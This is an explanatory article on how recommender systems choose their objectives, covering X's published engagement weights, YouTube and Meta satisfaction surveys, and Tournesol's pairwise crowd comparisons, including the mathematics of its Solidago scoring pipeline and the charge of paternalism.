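# Ranking content by crowd judgements of its quality, and the charge of paternalism

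## What is a recommender's objective, and why put crowd judgements in it?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the content each user of a service sees. Social media feeds, video sites, music services, news aggregators and online shops all use them. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually works without a query. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) traces today's systems back to the 1990s and notes that the need for filtering has since grown with the amount of material. YouTube said in 2021 that its recommendations drive more viewing on the site than channel subscriptions or search.

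Every recommender system has an objective, the quantity its designers build it to maximise. On the large platforms, this quantity has consisted mostly of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. Some systems also use crowd judgements, or use them instead. A crowd judgement is an explicit statement by one of many people about how good, reliable or worth recommending an item is.

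### From candidates to a feed

X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of its ranking code, which makes the process unusually easy to see. It first released its formula in 2023, a release that the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* describes as the first of its kind by a major social media platform. On 13 August 2026 the company also published the weights it uses in production, as Antipov reported in the Russian article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like", 2026).

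*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent walk-through of the August code, follows a single request from start to finish. The system begins by gathering a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the viewer follows, and others come from a search of the rest of the platform for posts that look promising for this viewer. A model then makes about sixty predictions for each candidate. Most are probabilities: that this viewer will like the post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, follow its author, mute the author or report the post. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

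score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here each p is a prediction and each w is its weight. The system then makes some corrections, such as multiplying the score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the author, and lowering the scores of second and later posts by the same person so that one prolific account cannot fill the screen. Finally, it sorts the posts by score, keeps the top 50, runs a final round of checks on what it may show, and displays 35.

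In August the weight was 0.5 on a like, 5 on a reply, 20 on copying a link and −234 on a report. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that these weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will take each action, not the number of people who have already taken it. Readers of the code were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are very rare, so their predicted probability is tiny and would have almost no effect on the sum without a large weight.

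An invented example shows how much the ranking depends on these weights. Suppose that two posts compete for the top of a feed and that only likes and replies count. Post A is a holiday photograph, and the model gives it a 20% chance of a like from this viewer and a 1% chance of a reply. Post B is a provocative remark about a football manager, with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. With the August weights, A scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15 and B scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.17, so B comes first. If the weight on replies is lowered from 5 to 2, A scores 0.12 and B scores 0.08, so A comes first. The order flips at a reply weight of 4, although the posts and the viewer's chances of liking or replying to them stay the same.

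X often makes changes of this sort. In the August code, it raised the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one reader's log of the releases, the weight on a like was 0.708 by December 2026, and the penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps. The model learns its probabilities from data, but the company sets the weights, and in doing so decides what its feed is for.

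### Why engagement, and what it leaves out

A recommender needs some objective to rank content. Stray and colleagues observe in their 2022 paper that a rule against promoting false news does not determine which of the remaining stories should come first. Engagement suited the purpose because every visit immediately produces huge amounts of it, without anyone having to ask users a question. It also carries information about satisfaction. YouTube finds that people are on average more satisfied with videos they like or share.

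Services also have a commercial motive when they rank content, but it does not dictate one particular metric. VentureBeat, in a 2022 article on alternatives to YouTube's ranking, equates engagement with ad views. The 2022 paper describes a looser connection. In many settings, better content ranking does not translate directly into revenue, and advertising-funded services often choose advertisements and content with separate recommenders that have different objectives. Subscription services need people to stay for months or years, which current systems are poor at optimising for.

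YouTube has repeatedly changed its ranking metric to fix flaws in the previous one. In 2008 the site ranked videos by popularity and produced one big "Trending" page, which few people used. When it moved to personal recommendations, it treated a click as a sign of satisfaction. By 2011 the company had noticed that people also clicked on videos that disappointed them. A viewer looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on several videos whose titles and thumbnails promised the match, and each time find a fan talking about it in a bedroom. Each click still counted in the video's favour. In 2012 YouTube added watch time to the metric, and views immediately fell by 20%. But people also stay up late watching things they later wish they had skipped, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as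 "valued watchtime". Few people answer these surveys, so a model predicts how everyone else would have answered.

In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) describe clickbait as one of the earliest recognised failures of recommender systems, and note that Yahoo and Facebook also turned to measuring how long a reader spends on a page after clicking. They warn that switching from clicks to time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. In October 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, announced two changes intended to make its ranking depend less on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

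These repairs address the gap between what people do and their reflective preferences, the term philosophers and designers use for what people would want after thinking it over. Participants in a Mozilla Foundation study of YouTube described watching "guilty pleasures", falling for clickbait and opening videos by accident, and they did not want more of these. In principle, a platform can close this gap by asking each viewer later, in a calmer moment, whether the time was well spent.

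Asking the viewer does not help with effects that the viewer cannot see or does not mind. YouTube concedes that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but still does not want to recommend it. A false claim about a vaccine may please the person who watches it and harm the people that person lives with. A viewer's clicks and honest survey answers do not reveal whether a video is accurate or how it affects others. This seems a better reason to consult a crowd than the late-night viewing, because here the viewer cannot supply the missing information.

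### How a value enters a ranking

Platforms have long tried to put more than engagement into their rankings, and Stray and colleagues (2021) find the same three steps in most of these efforts. Designers first identify an outcome they want more or less of and name it, for example "clickbait" or "healthy conversation". They then operationalise it by devising a procedure to detect it in particular items. Usually people label a set of examples, and a model trained on those labels scores everything else. Finally, designers adjust the system. They may add the measure to the ranking model's training, approve only product changes that improve the measure, or move individual items up or down when the feed is served.

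YouTube's handling of news and information follows this pattern. The company wanted fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules without doing so. It had human evaluators assess whether videos were misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful, trained a model to imitate the evaluators, and in 2019 began demoting the videos the model flagged. In the United States, watch time on such videos from recommendations outside viewers' subscriptions fell by 70%. More recently, an automated spam check on X has begun labelling posts that press people to reply. According to X's description, which Mick quotes, predicted replies no longer count towards a labelled post's rank, though Mick could not confirm that the last switch was on. If the football remark in the example above got this label, its score would drop from 0.17 to 0.02.

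Stray and colleagues object that this way of working is reactive, because designers deal with problems one at a time and often after they have spread. They also object that it favours the designers' moral views and the problems that affect them and their friends, because designers must notice a problem before anyone can measure it.

Crowd judgements partly answer the second complaint. These rankings already use human opinion, but it comes from evaluators following guidelines that the company approved. With crowd judgements, a wider group of people labels the items. If the question they are asked is broad enough, such as whether an item deserves wide recommendation, they also take over some of the first step, since nobody has to define clickbait before a rater can mark it down. The operator still controls the last step. In the example of the two posts, suppose raters give the photograph 0.8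 out of 1 and the provocation 0.3. If the operator adds these scores to the August formula with a weight of 0.1, the photograph wins by 0.23 to 0.20. With any weight below 0.04, the provocation still ranks first.

### Judging an item and predicting a viewer

Ranking by crowd judgements of quality differs from collaborative filtering, the technique from which modern recommender systems grew, though both draw on large numbers of people. YouTube gives the example of a viewer who likes certain tennis videos. If other people who like the same videos also enjoy jazz, the system may suggest jazz to this viewer, even if they have never played a jazz video. The other people's tastes serve as evidence about the viewer's taste, but none of those people has claimed that the jazz is good or that anyone else should hear it.

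A rater who supplies a crowd judgement makes a claim about the item. An aggregation rule then combines many raters' scores into a single score for the item, which can be the same for every viewer. This differs from predicting what each viewer will like, whether the prediction uses explicit ratings or viewing behaviour. Collaborative filtering, for example, can use other people's star ratings to guess yours. YouTube's satisfaction survey falls in between, because viewers state an explicit opinion of a video, but the company uses it mainly to predict how satisfied each new viewer would be.

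The most familiar form of crowd judgement is the upvote. On the discussion site Reddit, the number of upvotes determines how prominently a post or comment appears. Upvoting takes almost no effort, but research cited by VentureBeat found that a single extra upvote on a comment can lead to many more. Platforms also use surveys to ask fewer people more considered questions. Community Notes on X collects ratings of short explanatory notes that users write about posts, and uses the ratings to decide which notes everyone sees. Comparison platforms ask raters which of two items is better, and Tournesol is the most developed of these for online video.

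### Tournesol

Tournesol grew out of discussions about the safety of large-scale algorithms at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. One of its founders, Lê-Nguyên Hoang, is a scientist there who also makes science videos for YouTube. He told VentureBeat that a few friends spent a year building the platform in their spare time and set up a non-profit, the Tournesol Association, in April 2021. Contributors compare pairs of YouTube videos and indicate which one more people should see. The platform turns the comparisons into a score for each video and releases the public comparisons as open data. A browser extension, the Tournesol Association's *Tournesol Extension*, shows the recommendations on the YouTube home page, even to people without a Tournesol account.

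The Tournesol project describes its goal as finding "top videos of public utility", but its founding paper has the broader aim of building a large, secure database of deliberate human judgements that any recommender system could use. In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) argue that an algorithm is only as trustworthy as its training data, and that platforms train theirs on behaviour that anyone, including troll campaigns, can fake. Tournesol's Firefox extension had only 1,916 users in October 2025, and Hoang told VentureBeat in 2022 that the main limitation "by far" was a lack of data.

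Hoang also hopes to persuade the large information companies to use the scores, arguing that everyone has a stake in what recommender systems distribute, including people who never use social media. The scores would then shape the feeds of viewers who had never installed anything or heard of Tournesol. One objection is that such a ranking is paternalistic, because it interferes with viewers' choices without their consent and for their own good. Another is that deciding what people see is a political act, which the people whose feeds change never approved.

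## What are raters asked?

The question raters answer partly determines whether a ranking overrides viewers' choices, and for whose benefit. An aggregation rule can only combine the opinions people have given, so if raters said how much they enjoyed a video, no calculation can turn their answers into a judgement of its accuracy.

The order in which a rater ranks two videos can depend on the question she is asked, even if her opinion of each video stays the same. A platform might ask whether she liked a video, whether it was worth her time, whether it is accurate, or whether it should be recommended widely. For example, a nurse who restores harpsichords as a hobby might watch an hour-long lesson on replacing harpsichord strings, which she loves, and a video on how to recognise a stroke, which she has known for years. She would rank the harpsichord lesson higher on the first two questions and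 judge both videos accurate. But she would probably rank the stroke video higher on the last question, because anyone might need it one day and hardly anyone owns a harpsichord.

Whether a rater liked a video and found it worth the time are facts about her, and she knows them better than anyone else. Accuracy depends on the video and the world, so the nurse can judge it well for strokes and perhaps badly for monetary policy. To say whether a video should be widely recommended, a rater has to guess how strangers will react and decide which effects on them are good. She has much less evidence for this than for her own enjoyment, but it is the only one of the four questions that directly asks her to consider people who will never watch the video. Stray and colleagues describe a similar tension between individual and societal values, since entertaining material may satisfy people now while a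 society may have an interest in their being well informed.

### What the platforms ask

The large platforms mostly ask about the rater. When a viewer gives a video one or two stars, YouTube asks why the rating was so low. After four or five stars, it asks whether, for example, the video was inspirational or meaningful. YouTube's *Recommendations* page lists satisfaction surveys among the signals its system uses, along with viewing behaviour, likes, dislikes and subscriptions. Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) similarly describes some predictions based on behaviour and others based on survey answers.

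Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) gives more detail about one such survey, run on Reels, Facebook's feed of short videos. Every day, in randomly chosen viewing sessions, Meta asks a single question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. It reduces the answers to two classes and weights them to correct for differences between people who respond and people who do not. Meta then trains a small model on the answers, using the main ranking system's predictions as inputs, to estimate the probability that any given viewer would answer favourably about any given video. The final ranking formula uses this estimate to give some videos a modest boost and demote others.

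Meta had previously used rules of thumb to infer people's interests. When those rules identified a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the new model. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

Small changes in wording matter too. *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 conference paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and other Meta researchers, compared three questions on a large video platform in 18 countries. Some users said whether a video was worth their time, others how well it matched their interests, and others how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". Each question drew between 58,000 and 77,000 answers. Intention to return correlated with worth at 0.63 and with interest at 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the questions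 overlapped but were not interchangeable. Intention to return was more closely related to worth for videos on learning, motivation and do-it-yourself, and to interest for videos on celebrities, technology and fashion.

The researchers then tried to predict who would come back the next day. A model with data on behaviour, content and demographics was right 78% of the time. Adding a user's answer about returning raised its accuracy to 83%, while adding either of the other answers made no significant difference. They therefore built the question about returning into the ranking. A video moves up if the predicted probability of a favourable answer exceeds 0.76 and down if it is below 0.38. Over a 14-day trial, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%.

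Viewers seem to have been somewhat better served, but a ranking based on this kind of survey can still be close to one based on engagement. Bakhshi and colleagues judged the questions largely by how well the answers predicted another visit, and the question that did best was itself about making another visit. A company that cared more about time well spent might have kept the "worth your time" question even though it didn't improve the prediction. None of the three questions covers accuracy or effects on other people.

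### Tournesol's slider and its ten criteria

Tournesol's comparisons do ask about other people. The contributor picks two videos, which appear side by side, and answers by moving a slider towards one of them. In the 2021 version that Hoang and colleagues describe, the slider ran from 0 (the left-hand video is far better) to 100 (the right-hand video is far better), with 50 for videos that were about equal. Contributors could also state their confidence from 0 to 3, with 0 counting as no answer. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the scoring software that Tournesol adopted in 2023, describes the same basic task with judgements recorded from −10 to 10.

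By default, contributors judge content on only one criterion, "should be largely recommended", where "largely" means widely. The founders thought this was what ultimately mattered for a recommender system, and worried that a longer questionnaire would overwhelm newcomers. Contributors can also use the same slider for nine optional criteria, which the 2021 paper defines roughly as follows.

| Optional criterion | What a high-scoring video should do |
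|---|---|
| Reliable and not misleading | Leave nearly all viewers with a better understanding of the world, despite their biases |
| Important and actionable | Present facts and arguments with major consequences, and plans that would have a large impact |
| Engaging and thought-provoking | Attract a larger audience and make people curious or ready to question their beliefs |
| Encourages better habits | Motivate viewers to grow and improve themselves |
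| Clear and pedagogical | Help viewers follow everything that leads to the conclusion |
| Layman-friendly | Be accessible to a very large audience |
| Diversity and inclusion | Celebrate diversity and appeal to minority groups |
| Resilience to backfiring risks | Be safe to show to all sorts of viewers, with little risk of misunderstanding |
| Entertaining and relaxing | Entertain and relax viewers |

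All nine definitions concern a video's audience in general, even the one about entertainment. "Reliable and not misleading" requires more than factual accuracy, since a video made entirely of true statements would fail if it left most viewers with a worse picture of the world. Hoang and colleagues warn researchers, however, that most people will probably judge by the name of a criterion without reading the description closely. Somebody who sees only the words "diversity and inclusion" might think of the presenters, the subject or the range of political opinion in the video.

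Some of the criteria call for value judgements. Two raters could agree on every fact in a video that urges people to get up at five and work through the weekend, and still disagree about whether it encourages better habits. "Diversity and inclusion" rewards videos for celebrating diversity, which is a contested political position. Rating a video as "important" requires a view of what matters. "Clear and pedagogical" and "layman-friendly" are closer to being testable, for instance by quizzing viewers afterwards.

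The default question is no more neutral, but its values come from the raters. One contributor may move the slider towards a video because it celebrates diversity, and another may move it away for the same reason. The drawback is that the slider's position doesn't show why a rater put it there. The separate criteria show at least some of the reasons, and users can choose how much weight to give each criterion.

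In the data from May 2021 most criteria were only weakly correlated, which Hoang and colleagues took as a sign that their list was reasonable. The exceptions were "reliable and not misleading", "clear and pedagogical" and "resilience to backfiring risks", which tended to rise and fall together, as did "important and actionable" and "encourages better habits". Clear videos may mislead fewer people, or contributors who admire a video may move every slider towards it. The correlations are consistent with both explanations, but the extra sliders add independent evidence only if the first is right.

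The correlations were lower among the top 10% of videos. Selection commonly has this effect, because a video can reach the top by being very strong on one criterion despite being weak on another. For each of more than 50 videos, no other video scored higher on all ten criteria, so any single ranking of them has to trade one quality against another. Adding up the scores may be a poor way to do this. Hoang and colleagues point out that a reasonably reliable video seems vastly better than a misleading one, but an extremely reliable video does not seem vastly better than a reasonably reliable one.

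### Comparisons or stars?

Unlike YouTube, Tournesol does not ask for one to five stars. Its founders had two main worries about that scale. Contributors might overuse the ends, giving five stars to whatever they liked and one to whatever they didn't. They might also interpret the scale differently, so that one person's three stars meant the same as another's five. The 2021 paper gives the example of a mathematics video whose reviewers are all extremely rigorous. It could get a lower reliability score than a sloppier video on another topic just because that video's reviewers are easier to please.

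Asking raters to compare two items avoids the problem that some score more strictly than others. Suppose a severe rater would give two videos three stars and two, and a generous rater would give them five and four. Their ratings of each video differ by two stars, but both prefer the first video. Comparisons can also capture finer differences, because a rater who would give both videos four stars can still say which is slightly better.

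Raters still apply their own scales to some extent when they compare videos. They use a slider to record how much better one video is, and they differ about what counts as "much". In the 2021 data, one contributor kept close to the middle while another, who had rated similar videos, often went to the extremes. A comparison also doesn't measure how good either video is in absolute terms. Someone who compares two dreadful videos will still put one ahead, and placing that pair on the same scale as everyone else's takes further mathematics.

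The other drawback of comparisons is the effort they take. A rater can give stars as soon as a video ends, but to make a comparison, they must also have seen a second video and remember it well enough to weigh the two. Hoang and colleagues concede in the 2024 paper that comparisons seem "more cognitively demanding, implying lower user retention", which is a serious problem for a project limited mainly by a lack of data. They accept this partly because comparisons may produce more thoughtful judgements, and they cite research linking thoughtful judgements to less exclusion of people outside one's own group.

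### Quick and deliberate choices

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people favour their own group more when they choose in a hurry, and whether an algorithm trained on hurried choices reproduces that extra favouritism. In the first experiment, 981 Americans each picked four films from a list of recommendations by strangers. The researchers randomly assigned each film a recommender's name that signalled race and gender. Rushed participants had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds, while the others had 15 minutes and a clock that counted in minutes.

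Without the rush, participants chose films recommended by outsiders at a rate of 17.8%, and were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group. This gap was only marginally significant. With the rush, it was 3.1 points and clearly significant. A second experiment, with 753 white men, did not repeat the pattern. The gap was 0.8 points without the rush and 0.5 points with it. Neither differed significantly from zero, but the sample was too small to rule out a bias of about two points in either condition.

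Agan and colleagues then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, and had both rank films for the same participants, whose choices had not been used in training. In the first experiment, the "rushed" algorithm ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than others, while the "unrushed" algorithm ranked them about one place higher. In the second, the figures were 3.3 and 1.9. An algorithm averages over many people's choices, so it can pick up a tendency too faint to show in the raw data, and sorting by small differences then magnifies it. This could explain why both algorithms in the second experiment showed some bias. It is harder to explain why the rushed one showed more, since the rushed participants had, if anything, shown slightly less bias.

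The economists also studied Facebook, asking 662 American users to share their screens and rate the posts from people among the first 60 items in their News Feed, from 1 for "can skip" to 7 for posts they definitely wanted to see. Because Black participants tended to use higher numbers, the researchers adjusted each person's ratings to that person's own average. This addressed the problem that worried Tournesol's founders, that people use rating scales differently. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, News Feed ranked those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. The researchers also checked "People You May Know", which suggests new friends, for 436 of the users and found no detectable bias. In India, they studied 200 participants and defined groups by religion. News Feed ranked own-group posts 1.11 places higher there, and the friend suggestions again showed no clear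 bias.

A separate survey of 300 people found that users deliberate more over adding a friend than over interacting with a post, which fits the theory. But the two Facebook systems differ in many other ways, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge, so the audit cannot isolate haste as the cause. The audit's more useful result for rankings built on explicit judgements may be that American users showed no significant preference for their own race when they said which posts they wanted to see, even though the ranking was biased.

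This supports asking people and giving them time. It is much weaker support for using comparisons instead of stars, because the participants in the film experiment all did the same kind of task and only the time pressure varied. Someone can think hard about a star rating or move a slider without thinking. The evidence on haste is also still limited. Agan (2025), a trial registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*, describes a larger rerun with two groups of 1,600 white men, one to test the original five-minute limit and the other to test a one-minute limit. Each group was large enough to detect a 2.1-point effect of rushing, which is more than the 1.7-point difference in the first experiment.

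Since 2021, Tournesol has recorded how long contributors take over each comparison and how they move the slider, in the hope of learning which ratings express reflective preferences. A contributor who hesitates, moves the slider back and settles near the middle may have thought harder than one who pushes it straight to the end, or may just have found the two videos hard to choose between.

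## How do many ratings become one score?

Each comparison gives Tournesol one number, the position of the slider. The platform publishes a score between −100 and 100 for every video. Solidago, its scoring software, estimates scores for each rater separately, puts the raters on a common scale, sets the zero point, combines everyone's scores for each video and compresses the result. Most of the arithmetic is simple, but at each step somebody had to pick a number, and some of those numbers can reverse the order of two videos or keep a video out of the recommendations.

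### One rater's scores

The usual tool for turning comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Zermelo on what he called playing strengths, though it takes its name from Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. The model gives each item a strength γ and assumes that items win in proportion to their strengths:

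P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

A tennis player of strength 3 should therefore beat a player of strength 1 in three matches out of four. Statisticians usually use the logarithm of a player's strength as the score, because the chance of winning then depends only on the difference between the two players' scores. Adding 5 to every player's score doesn't change the predictions, so the scores can be used to rank the players but not to tell whether any of them is good.

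The original model handles only wins and losses, while Tournesol's slider records degrees of preference. Hoang and colleagues therefore use a generalised version in Solidago. It rescales the slider so that its position r runs from −1 to 1, and writes d for the gap between the rater's underlying scores for the two videos. The model assumes that the probability of each slider position is proportional to e^(rd). If d is zero, all positions are equally likely. As d grows, the probability piles up at the end nearer the better video, and the average position becomes

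average r = coth d − 1/d

where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent. Suppose the nurse who restores harpsichords moves the slider halfway from the centre towards the stroke video, so that r = 0.5. A gap of about 1.8 makes this the average position, since coth 1.8 is 1.056 and 1/1.8 is 0.556.

To find the scores for all of a rater's videos at once, the software minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly a set of scores fits her answers:

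loss = sum over videos of s²/(2σ²) + sum over comparisons of (log(sinh d / d) − rd)

Here s is a video's score and sinh is the hyperbolic sine. With one comparison at r = 0.5, the part in brackets is smallest when d is about 1.8. The other part is a prior, a starting assumption that scores are near zero unless the answers indicate otherwise. Its strength depends on σ, which is 7 in Tournesol's default settings, as documented in *Pipeline*. For the nurse, the prior reduces the gap from 1.8 to 1.7, so the stroke video gets about 0.85 and the harpsichord lesson about −0.85.

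The prior matters much more near the ends of the slider. The table shows the gap that a single comparison implies.

| Slider position, out of 10 | Gap without the prior | Gap with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 10.0 | 6.1 |
| 10 | infinite | 9.9 |

Without a prior, if a rater pushed the slider all the way even once, one video would score infinitely higher than the other. Even with a prior, the last notch of the slider widens the gap between the two scores more than the first five notches combined.

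Scores also let the software infer comparisons that nobody made. If the nurse prefers the stroke video to the harpsichord lesson by half the slider, and the harpsichord lesson to a film about spoons by the same amount, the model adds the two gaps and estimates that she prefers the stroke video to the spoon film by about 3.6, before the prior is applied. Fang and colleagues point out that simple methods that count how often each item wins don't use such chains of comparisons. On a site where each person compares a tiny fraction of the videos, these chains provide most of the available information.

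The model assumes that each rater's preferences fit on a single scale. A hundred videos make 4,950 possible pairs, and the model describes all of them with 99 independent numbers. If the nurse prefers the strokes to the harpsichords, the harpsichords to the spoons and the spoons to the strokes, each by half the slider, no set of scores can reproduce her answers. The software gives all three videos zero, as it would if she had found them equally good. She might have been careless or compared each pair on a different quality, which is easy to do when the only question is whether a video "should be largely recommended".

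*The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) studies a model that learns from comparisons and direct ratings together, which might spare contributors some of the effort of comparing. It proves that adding or removing one judgement changes a rater's scores by no more than a fixed amount. This bound grows with the square of the prior's width and in proportion to the largest answer that raters may give. If answers had no limit, the bound would be infinite, which is a good reason to use a slider with fixed endpoints.

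### A common scale

Suppose one rater compares only lectures by Nobel laureates, and another only clips of people falling off trampolines. The prior centres both sets of scores near zero, so the dullest lecture may get −1 and the best fall +1. Averaging the scores would then rank the best fall above the dullest lecture, although nobody has expressed that opinion. Raters also differ in how much of the slider they use.

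The problem resembles comparing temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, which you convert by multiplying by one number and adding another. Solidago finds both numbers for each rater with an algorithm called Mehestan, which uses the videos that raters have in common. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) describes the algorithm.

Mehestan first multiplies the nurse's scores to match the scale other raters use. She put the stroke video and the harpsichord lesson 1.7 apart. If other raters who scored both typically put them 3.4 apart, she seems to use half their scale, so the algorithm doubles her scores to 1.7 and −1.7. If the others' scores for these two videos are on average 1 point higher than her doubled scores, it then adds 1 to all her scores, giving the two videos 2.7 and −0.7. With real data, it combines such ratios and differences across many shared videos and raters, using averages that limit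 any one person's influence. By default, at most 100 active contributors serve as the reference for the rest.

*Robust Sparse Voting* proves two main properties of the method. The first is a limit on any single voter's effect, which the algorithm secures by giving each of its internal averages a seventh of the total allowance. The second, "sparse unanimity", means that if all voters have the same underlying preferences, but each scores only a few items on a private scale, the algorithm recovers those preferences once enough people take part. The stricter the limit on each voter, the more voters the algorithm needs to do this. On a small platform the correction will often be incomplete, and the trampolines will keep some of their advantage.

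Mehestan also has to treat a wide spread of scores as a habit of expression. Someone who moves the slider to the end every time may do so out of habit, or may think the differences between videos are enormous. The data look the same in both cases, so the algorithm shrinks the scores in both. This is a loss for people who believe that strong feelings deserve extra weight, but the alternative would also give extra weight to everyone who uses the ends of the slider out of habit.

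### Where zero lies

The raters now share a scale, but its zero is still arbitrary. Tournesol treats a video that nobody has rated as having a score of zero, so the position of zero determines whether a rated video ranks above an unrated one.

Contributors choose which videos to compare, and they probably don't choose at random. Much of the statistical theory of comparisons assumes that the choice of items has nothing to do with their quality, as Fang and colleagues note, but that is hard to believe of Tournesol. If the rated videos are mostly good, setting zero at their middle, an obvious choice, would rank half of them below a video picked at random from YouTube.

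Solidago instead assumes that 15% of rated videos are worse than a random one. If 15% of the scores lie below −1.1, it adds roughly 1.1 to all of them, so that the remaining 85% are above zero. It then standardises the spread of the scores, because later steps use fixed numbers that need a known scale. The 15% is an assumption about YouTube and the contributors' taste. Assuming 30% would lower every score without changing the order of any one rater's videos, and a video that had just qualified for recommendation might no longer qualify.

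### Mean, median or low quantile

Each video now has a list of comparable scores, one from each person who rated it. How should they become one?

Suppose ten people rate two videos. Five give video A +2 and five give it −1, while all ten give video B +0.4. The mean is 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, so A ranks higher. The median is the score with half of the ratings on either side. Any number between −1 and 2 splits A's ratings equally, so the median alone doesn't determine which video ranks higher. The usual convention is to take the midpoint, 0.5, which again puts A ahead.

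The 20% quantile is the score with a fifth of the raters below it and four fifths above. It is −1 for A and 0.4 for B, so B wins. Tournesol chose this rule, which roughly measures how good a video seems to the people near the bottom of the list. The high scores from A's five admirers therefore don't raise A's result.

Using the mean is reasonable if a score measures how much good a video would do, because A then does more good in total and a rule that prefers B loses some of that good. But this requires the numbers to measure benefit on a scale that means the same for everyone, and Mehestan partly assumes such a scale. The mean also rewards exaggeration. One hostile rater who gave B −10 would lower its mean from 0.4 to −0.64.

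The case for the low quantile is that a widely recommended video also reaches people who never looked for it. If half of the raters think A would do harm, a cautious recommender has a reason to hold it back even if the other half love it. However, the score doesn't depend on who objects, so five people who disagree about everything else count the same as five members of one political party. Bridging takes this into account by giving extra credit to agreement between people who usually disagree.

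### Limiting each rater's pull

An ordinary median or quantile has a weakness when few people vote. If a video has one rater, her score is the mean, the median and every quantile at once. Solidago therefore uses regularised versions, which hold the result near zero until enough people have pulled it away. For the median, the combined score z is the number that minimises

z²/(2L) + sum over raters of w × |z − x|

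where x is a rater's score for the video, w is her voting right and L is a constant that Tournesol sets at 0.1.

In the formula, each rater pulls z towards her own score with a force equal to her voting right, which is 1 for a fully trusted contributor and less for others. The force does not depend on distance, so a rater at +50 pulls no harder than one at +2. Another force, equal to z/L, or 10z, pulls z back towards zero, and z settles where the forces balance. Under a mean, each rater's pull grows with her distance from the result, so raters can gain influence by exaggerating. Tournesol's 2021 algorithm followed a similar principle, which Hoang and colleagues called "one contributor, one unit force".

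Because the spring stiffens by 10 for every unit that z moves, adding one rater with full voting rights can shift z by at most 0.1, whatever score she gives. Mathematicians call this Lipschitz resilience. *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces* (2026) describes how an aggregation rule this robust cannot be exact, so the result may fall short of a score even if all the raters agree on it. If two raters both give a video 0.4, for example, the combined score is 0.2. As more raters join, the spring matters less and the result approaches the score they agree on.

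### The threshold of 20

The last step squeezes the combined score into the range from −100 to 100:

published score = 100 × z / √(1 + z²)

The published scores keep the videos in the same order as the combined scores. A combined score of 1 becomes 71, a combined score of 2 becomes 89, and no published score quite reaches 100. Tournesol recommends a video only if its published score is at least 20.

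With the regularised median, the threshold keeps two friends from promoting a video by themselves. Two enthusiasts with full voting rights pull upwards with a combined force of 2, which the spring balances when 10z = 2, so z is 0.2 and the published score is 19.6. A third enthusiast raises z to 0.3 and the score to 28.7. Their degree of enthusiasm makes no difference as long as they all rate the video above 0.3.

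Tournesol's developers introduced the threshold in August 2023 as a "presumption of non-recommendability". In a forum post the same day, Jakylla (2023), a Tournesol user, reported that a video would need at least three contributors. Jakylla also reported that scores had moved towards the middle, with a former 60 now at about 45 and a former −25 at about 0, but that the overall ranking was much the same and the old top 20 was still there. This is one user's impression, but it makes sense that the change would affect videos with two or three raters more than the favourites.

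### How much does an objector count?

The calculation with three enthusiasts applies to the median, but Tournesol uses the 20% quantile. Making the upward and downward pulls unequal in strength gives a quantile other than the median. For the 20% quantile, a rater who wants a lower score pulls four times as hard as one who wants a higher score, so the score balances when four fifths of the raters pull it up and one fifth pull it down.

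The formula printed in the Solidago paper reverses these weights. At a setting of 0.2 it gives the 80% quantile, which favours the fifth of raters who like a video most, and the derivative in the appendix is consistent with this. The paper's text and one of its propositions describe the 20% quantile instead, so the printed formula most likely contains a slip. Tournesol's documentation gives the setting, "quantile=0.2", but not the formula that the software applies. The difference is large enough to be worth checking in the running code.

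Correcting the direction also changes how many enthusiasts a video needs. The promise that no rater can move the score by more than 0.1 limits the downward pull to 1 and the upward pull to 0.25. Eight enthusiasts then have a combined force of 2 and get the video to 19.6, so it takes nine, who get it to 22. Letting enthusiasts pull with a force of 1 and objectors with a force of 4 would keep the three-person minimum, but a single objector could then move the score by 0.4.

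The table gives the published scores for the two videos with ten raters, treating every rater's score as exactly known.

| Aggregation rule | Video A (five at +2, five at −1) | Video B (ten at +0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 45 | 37 |
| 20% quantile, not regularised | −71 | 37 |
| Regularised median | 0 | 37 |
| Regularised 20% quantile | −35 | 24 |
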